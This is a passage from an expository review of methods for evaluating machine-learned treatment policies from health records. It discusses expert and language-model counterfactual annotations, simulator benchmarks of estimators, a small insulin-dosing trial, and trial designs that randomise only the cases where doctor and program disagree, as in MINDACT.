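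Annotation can also help with hidden confounding, which the other methods cannot remove. Suppose again that B does nothing for severe patients and that doctors gave it mostly to the robust ones. An expert who reads the notes will see that 180 of the 300 severe discrepant patients are frail. If the expert also knows that B is no better than A, the annotations will add up to 120 good outcomes instead of 150, and the estimated gain will be the true 0.012. But an expert who has only noticed that patients on B tend to do better will carry the confounding into the annotations.

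The experts' task is much harder over a course of treatment, because an annotation must cover everything that would follow if the patient received the other treatment now and the policy chose all the later ones. Doctors can more easily imagine what would follow under usual care, so Tang and Wiens also test annotations that assume usual care, with and without a correction from a model fitted to the records. They use a sepsis simulator and 50 datasets of 1,000 simulated patients each. The error in the table is the root-mean-square difference from the true value, and the rank correlation is 1 if the estimates put a set of policies in the right order.

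| Estimate | Error | Rank correlation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling without annotations | 0.113 | 0.60 | 77 |
| Annotations added as extra patients | 0.128 | 0.09 | 207 |
| Weighted annotations, perfect | 0.013 | 0.995 | 994 |
| Weighted annotations assuming usual care | 0.070 | 0.96 | 994 |
| The same, corrected with a model | 0.028 | 0.98 | 994 |

The simulator generated these annotations, so the results show what good annotations could achieve, not how good doctors' annotations are. The effective sample size is the same for perfect annotations as for those that are wrong about later care, because it measures only precision.

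Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *CANDOR* that imperfect annotations can make an estimate worse. They compared three ways of including annotations in a doubly robust estimate and recommended using them only to fit the outcome model. The correction term then uses only recorded outcomes, so it can remove an expert's error just as it can a model's, provided that some similar patients received the treatment.

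When the doctors' prescribing probabilities are known, errors in the annotations do not bias this kind of estimate, but they can make it less precise. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) derives how many annotations are worth collecting. Suppose an analyst fits the outcome model to 100 severe patients on B and has annotations that are too optimistic by 0.10 but otherwise vary as much as real outcomes. By the paper's formula, it is best to add about ten annotations, which cuts the part of the squared error that annotations affect by only 5%. Adding an unlimited number would make that part five times as large as it is with no annotations. With five patients on B instead of 100, unlimited annotations of the same quality would cut it by nearly three quarters. Annotations therefore help most where there are fewest records.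 In the paper's own tests, spending a fixed budget according to the formula reduced the mean squared error by 21% in a synthetic clinical problem and by 11% in an education problem with language models as annotators.

### Language models as annotators

Because experts' time is expensive, *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) used language models to produce the annotations. The records came from hospital patients outside intensive care who received potassium or concentrated saline through a drip. Each prompt contained a description of the patient's condition four hours before treatment, a summary of the relevant guidance from a medical reference work, and a question about what the patient's potassium or sodium would have been after a different dose. A formula then turned the predicted level into a reward, which was 1 inside the normal range and decreased as the level moved further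 outside it. A regression fitted to both the annotations and the recorded outcomes predicted the reward for each dose.

To measure the error, the researchers divided the patients into two groups and learned the dosing pattern of each. They used one group's records to estimate the value of the other group's pattern, then compared the estimate with that other group's average recorded reward, which they took as the truth. When they divided patients by sex, the two patterns were almost the same and annotations added little. When they used patients on low doses to evaluate high doses, annotations reduced the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. The improvement levelled off after about 700 annotations for potassium and 500 for sodium, and combining two language models did no better than using the better one alone.

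The large reductions occurred where the comparison was weakest. A regression fitted only to low doses has to extrapolate to high ones, so almost any sensible information about high doses would help. Patients on high doses probably also started with lower levels, so their average reward may differ from what the low-dose patients would have obtained on the same doses.

The researchers could check the models' predictions only for doses that patients actually received. For those doses, the models classified the later potassium level as low, normal or high with F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.89, and the later sodium level with scores of 0.74 to 0.81. This check has the same weakness as the correlations reported for nearest-neighbour imputation, because a model could predict the next potassium level well from the last one and still misjudge the effect of the dose. The risk is modest for potassium, because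 the response to a dose is fairly predictable and medical references describe it. But to judge whether a particular patient would do better on metformin than on insulin, a language model can draw only on published trials and the habits of the doctors whose writing it learned from.

### Reading the charts of discrepant patients

Doctors can also review a program's recommendations without estimating a value. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared a program that recommends daily insulin doses for hospital patients with an expert panel, which set 226 reference doses for 40 patients. The average difference from the panel's doses was 1.18 units for the program, 1.46 for doctors with one to three years of experience, 1.27 for those with four to seven years, and 0.95 for those with eight or more. In a separate blinded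 review, the panel also rated whole insulin regimens for effectiveness, safety and acceptability.

A review like this can catch a dangerous dose before a patient receives it. It is limited as evidence of benefit because it measures agreement with the panel, so a program that was better than the panel would lose marks wherever it was right and the panel was wrong. Tang and Wiens add that such reviews are hard to standardise and prone to confirmation bias.

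Reviewers also need to know which charts to read, since a large dataset can contain thousands of discrepant patients. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, simulate what would have happened to each recorded patient under the policy and pick out those whose simulated outcome differs from the recorded one. They first use the records to learn how patients respond to each treatment, modeling a patient's outcome as the combined result of the treatment and a set of random factors. For each patient, they infer which random factors are consistent with the recorded outcome, then keep those factors fixed and change the treatment.

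These individual answers depend on an assumption that no data can test. Consider the 300 severe patients on A, of whom 120 did well and 180 did badly. If severity is the only confounder, 150 of them would have done well on B, but the records do not show which 150. The 120 who did well on A might all have done well on B, along with 30 of the others. Or B might have helped 150 of the 180 who did badly and harmed all 120 who did well. For a patient who did badly on A, the chance of doing well on B could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 83%. A randomised trial of any size could not narrow this range, because each patient takes only one drug.

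Oberst and Sontag choose an answer by assuming counterfactual stability, which means that a patient's outcome can change only to one that the new treatment makes more likely relative to the one that occurred. B makes doing well more likely, so no patient who did well on A would do badly on B, and a patient who did badly on A would have a 17% chance of doing well on B. This is plausible for a drug that is simply stronger, but less so for one that works differently and could help some patients while harming others. The assumption doesn't affect the policy's average value, so the simulated outcomes can guide reviewers but add nothing to the estimate.

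Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 sepsis patients under a near-perfect doctor, hid glucose and diabetes from the data, and trained a policy on what remained. Weighted importance sampling and a model-based estimate both rated the policy above the doctor, although it was actually worse. The simulated counterfactuals were just as optimistic, but they also identified the 10% of patients who had died and whom the policy would supposedly have saved. For one of these patients, the policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low, a problem that a doctor with the full chart would notice at once. The model had learned that patients with three normal vital signs usually go home once treatment stops, but its data did not include the fourth, glucose.

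### Simulated patients, whose true outcomes are known

In a simulator, researchers can run a policy and measure its real value, then check how close each estimator came using only recorded data. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2021) is the largest general comparison. It tested 33 estimators in eight artificial, non-medical environments, including small networks of states, grids and a driving game. No estimator was best in every condition. The most reliable, a hybrid of weighting and fitted Q-evaluation, came within 10% of the best result in only 30% of conditions, and fitted Q-evaluation alone did so in 24%.

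The difference between the two policies mattered at least as much as the length of the course. Starting from a short course and similar policies, lengthening the course made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them about 100 times less accurate. Doubly robust methods often did worse than a plain outcome model when the researchers had to estimate the behaviour policy or when the environment was partly random, as it is with patients. But they did much better when the recorded state left out relevant information, as health records do. An analyst with health records therefore can't choose a method from these results alone.

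In *EpiCare*, Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick (2024) built a simulator of long-term care that generates invented diseases with hidden stages, 16 possible treatments, side effects and a chance of remission. They trained several kinds of policy on data from simulated randomised trials and evaluated them on another 131,072 simulated patients per disease. The table gives the root-mean-square error for a policy that imitates the trial's treatment choices and for two that learn better ones. For scale, in one of the eight diseases the average reward was 24 for the imitating policy and 79 for conservative Q-learning.

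| Estimator | Imitation | Deep Q-network | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 2.3 | 35.4 | 37.7 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 2.3 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 2.3 | 57.9 | 56.0 |
| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 6.7 | 44.4 | 46.9 |
| Outcome model | 12.3 | 93.5 | 106.4 |

The estimates were accurate for the policy that matches the treatment already in the data, but nobody needs to evaluate that policy. For the better policies, the outcome model's error was larger than the difference in reward between good and mediocre treatment, and only weighted importance sampling had an error small enough to be useful. The test conditions were favourable, since treatment was random given the recorded history and each test had far more patients than the 2,876 in the largest trial that randomises patients again at later stages. However,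 the outcome model was a simple regression, and the comparison included neither fitted Q-evaluation nor a doubly robust method.

Results from 2026 are no more reassuring for policies that depart from common practice. One estimator tested in *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) typically gave a policy a value of 0.206 in ICU-Sepsis, the simulated intensive-care unit, when the true value was 0.833. Survival counts as 1 and death as 0, so the estimated survival rate was 21% for a policy that saves 83% of patients.

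Alif and colleagues tested whether it is safer to compare policies by ranges than by single estimates. Their method declares one policy better than another only if the lowest value the first could have exceeds the highest value the second could have, allowing for any effects of rarely given treatments. On a sepsis simulator, when they knew exactly how patients respond to the common treatments, none of 152,237 declarations was wrong. When they estimated those responses from 2,000 to 10,000 simulated hospital stays, 10.6% were wrong. Most of the errors came from comparisons between policies that use only common treatments, so poor overlap did not cause them. In one setting, five policies had estimated values of 0.444 to 0.453, against 0.440 for a sixth. Their true values were 0.364 to 0.422, against 0.431 for the sixth, and all 89 declarations in their favour were wrong.

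Hiding diabetes from the data raised the share of wrong declarations from 7.5% to 43.7%. Alif and colleagues also calculated ranges wide enough to be valid at these sample sizes. In the sepsis simulator, these ranges covered 94% of all possible values and could not separate any two policies. Researchers working with a few thousand patients therefore cannot yet have both a conclusion and a guarantee, unless they add assumptions about how similar patients or treatments are.

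A policy's true value is unknown for real patients, but researchers can check whether evaluation methods agree. Luo, Pan and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset for *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024). The ranking of learned policies changed with the evaluation metric and with how the researchers defined states and rewards, and sometimes a random policy came out ahead. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) scores several policies on 500 sepsis patients by a doubly robust estimate and by fitted Q-evaluation. Two of them, including one that picks treatments at random, scored negative on the doubly robust estimate and positive on fitted Q-evaluation. Only one learned policy beat the clinicians by both methods, and the effective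 sample size was low for every policy that departed from the clinicians' practice.

A simulator, where a policy's true value is known, can show that an estimator fails, and a method that fails in an easy case deserves little trust in a hard one. Success in a simulator is weaker evidence, because real patients are treated for reasons that nobody programmed into it. When the simulator is itself learned from hospital records, like the one Pickard and colleagues built, the known value holds only within the learned model, which may have learned the confounding in those records.

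### Sixteen patients on recommended insulin doses

Trials of treatment policies learned from records are rare. Zhao reviewed work up to 2025 and found mostly retrospective studies, with too few prospective ones to combine their results. An insulin-dosing program by Wang, Liu and colleagues is one of the few to have reached patients. They trained it on the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, covering 119,941 days of treatment. One part predicts how a patient's glucose will respond, and another learns doses by using those predictions to plan while imitating doctors. Before starting a trial, the team tested the program retrospectively, compared it with doctors and ran a prospective study inside a hospital's computer system.

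The trial enrolled 16 patients and had no control group. The patients did not know the details of their assignment. Average daily blood glucose, the main outcome, fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (P < 0.01). No patient had severe hypoglycaemia or high glucose with ketosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

The fall in glucose does not show that the program doses insulin better than doctors do. Hospital staff adjust insulin when glucose is too high, so it would usually fall under their care as well. Regular hospital meals also help, and patients who start with unusually high readings tend to have lower ones later regardless of treatment. In the earlier comparison, the program's doses were about as close to the expert panel's as those of doctors with several years of experience, so those doctors might well have achieved a similar fall. The absence of severe events is also weak evidence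 of safety. If the true risk were 17% per patient, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the 16 patients had one.

The trial can show that the program works on a ward, that doctors there can use it, and that it causes no harm common enough to show up in 16 patients. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe it as a feasibility trial and call for larger ones. The next step would be to add a control group and work out how many patients the trial then needs.

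### Randomising only the discrepant patients

The simplest way for a hospital to test the learned policy from the group of 1,000 is to assign every patient at random to the policy or to the doctors' usual care. But for 58% of patients, the policy and the doctors would choose the same drug. These patients add nothing to the difference between the groups, and the variation in their outcomes makes that difference harder to detect.

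The hospital could instead ask the doctor to record an intended prescription before seeing the program's recommendation. If the two agree, the patient gets that drug. If they differ, the patient is randomly assigned one of the two drugs. The trial directly measures the average gain among patients for whom they differ, and multiplying it by their share of all patients gives the overall gain. The figures below assume a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the true difference at the usual 5% significance level.

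| | All patients | Discrepant patients only |
|---|---|---|
| Do well on the doctors' choice | 63.8% | 48.6% |
| Do well on the policy's choice | 68.0% | 58.6% |
| Difference | 4.2 points | 10 points |
| Patients to randomise | about 3,990 | about 770 |
| Patients to assess | about 3,990 | about 1,840 |

The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to the variance of the outcome divided by the square of the difference between its arms. If outcomes varied equally in both designs, the discrepant-only trial would need 0.42² = 0.18 times as many patients as the all-patient trial. Here it needs about a fifth as many, because outcomes vary most when success rates are near 50%. It still has to assess 1,840 patients to find 770 discrepant ones, but that is less than half the number the all-patient trial needs.

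Randomising only the patients for whom doctors and program disagree reduces a trial's size more when they seldom disagree. The New York glucose policy differed from the doctors at 13.9% of encounters, where Zheng and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.30 points of A1c. With a standard deviation of 1.8 points, a trial would need to assess about 8,100 patients and randomise the roughly 1,130 for whom they disagreed. If A1c varied as much among all patients, a trial that included everyone would need to randomise about 50 times as many.

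Random assignment also removes the hidden confounding that no analysis of the records could detect. If drug B does nothing for severe patients and the estimated benefit came from frailty, the true average gain among discrepant patients is 12/420, or about 0.03, instead of 0.10. A trial of 770 patients would then usually find no significant difference, and the hospital would learn that the estimate from its records was too high.

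MINDACT, a large breast-cancer trial, set the precedent for randomising only the patients about whom two methods disagree. Cardoso, van 't Veer and colleagues reported its main results in *70-Gene Signature as an Aid to Treatment Decisions in Early-Stage Breast Cancer* (2016). The trial compared two ways of deciding who needs chemotherapy after surgery: a standard assessment based on features such as tumour size, and a test of the activity of 70 genes in the tumour. Of the 6,693 women enrolled, both methods put 2,745 at low risk, and they went without chemotherapy. Both put 1,806 at high risk, and doctors offered them chemotherapy. The methods disagreed about the remaining 2,142, or 32%, and the trial randomly chose which method to follow for each of these women.

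The main question concerned women at high risk by the standard assessment but low risk by the gene test. Of those who did not have chemotherapy, 94.7% were alive after five years with no distant spread of the cancer. The lower end of the 95% interval was 92.5%, above the 92% that the researchers had set in advance as acceptable. Survival without distant spread was about 1.5 points higher among similar women who had chemotherapy, a difference that chance could explain. Randomising the other 4,551 women between the two methods would have added no information, because both methods gave them the same treatment.

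MINDACT compared two fixed rules, which researchers can apply to any patient in the same way, but a doctor's intended prescription can change during a trial. A doctor who knows that a program will check the prescription may choose more carefully, and one who has seen many of the program's recommendations may begin to anticipate them. Either change would shrink the difference between the groups and make past records less reliable for estimating how often doctor and program disagree. Randomising whole clinics would limit these effects but require more patients, because patients at the same clinic resemble each other.

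Before randomising any patients, a hospital can measure how often the program and its doctors disagree by running the program on live data without showing its recommendations. Zhao places this silent deployment between tests on outside records and limited use by doctors. It can reveal delayed laboratory results, missing values and a rate of disagreement different from that in the old records. The hospital can also collect doctors' reasons at the time of each choice, which are the missing information behind confounding by indication. But patients still receive the treatment the doctor chose, so the outcome of the recommended treatment remains unobserved whenever the two disagree.

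### Overrides and later decisions

Doctors must also agree to random assignment, and they will refuse it for some patients. A doctor who prescribes insulin because tablets have already failed is unlikely to let a trial assign the patient to metformin. The trial would then exclude many of the cases that contributed most to the New York estimate, and its result would apply only to patients for whom the doctor thought either drug reasonable.

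The program gives advice and the doctor decides. Zhao therefore argues that the intervention to evaluate is the combined behaviour of doctors and program, which depends on how the program presents its advice and how easily doctors can override it. A trial can evaluate this combination by randomising whether the doctor sees the recommendation in a discrepant case. If doctors followed it 60% of the time, and those patients benefited as much as the others would have, the difference would shrink from 10 points to 6 and the trial would need about 2,100 patients instead of 770. But doctors don't override at random. If they rejected B for frail patients who could not tolerate it, the advice could do more good than following the policy every time, whereas much of the policy's benefit would be lost if they rejected B out of habit.

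A trial that randomises one decision also leaves out the later ones. In the two-visit version of the example, randomising only the first choice would give a gain of 0.071, and randomising only the second would give 0.042. These figures do not sum to the gain from following the policy throughout. Micro-randomised trials of phone apps such as HeartSteps randomise messages many times per person, but they too measure the effect of a single message. Zhao notes that they often measure a short-term response, such as walking, rather than lasting health.

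To measure the whole policy, a trial can randomise each patient once, at the first visit where doctor and program disagree, and keep the patient in the same group from then on. Both groups are treated the same way before that visit, so patients whose doctors never depart from the policy can still be left out. This reduces the number of patients needed, but by less as courses of treatment get longer. If agreement were independent from one encounter to the next, only about 17% of New York patients with 12 encounters would match the glucose policy throughout, and the trial would need about 70% as many patients as one that randomised everybody. In the two-visit example, it would need just as many, because the policy starts a drug at the first visit and no doctor does, so every patient would be randomised.
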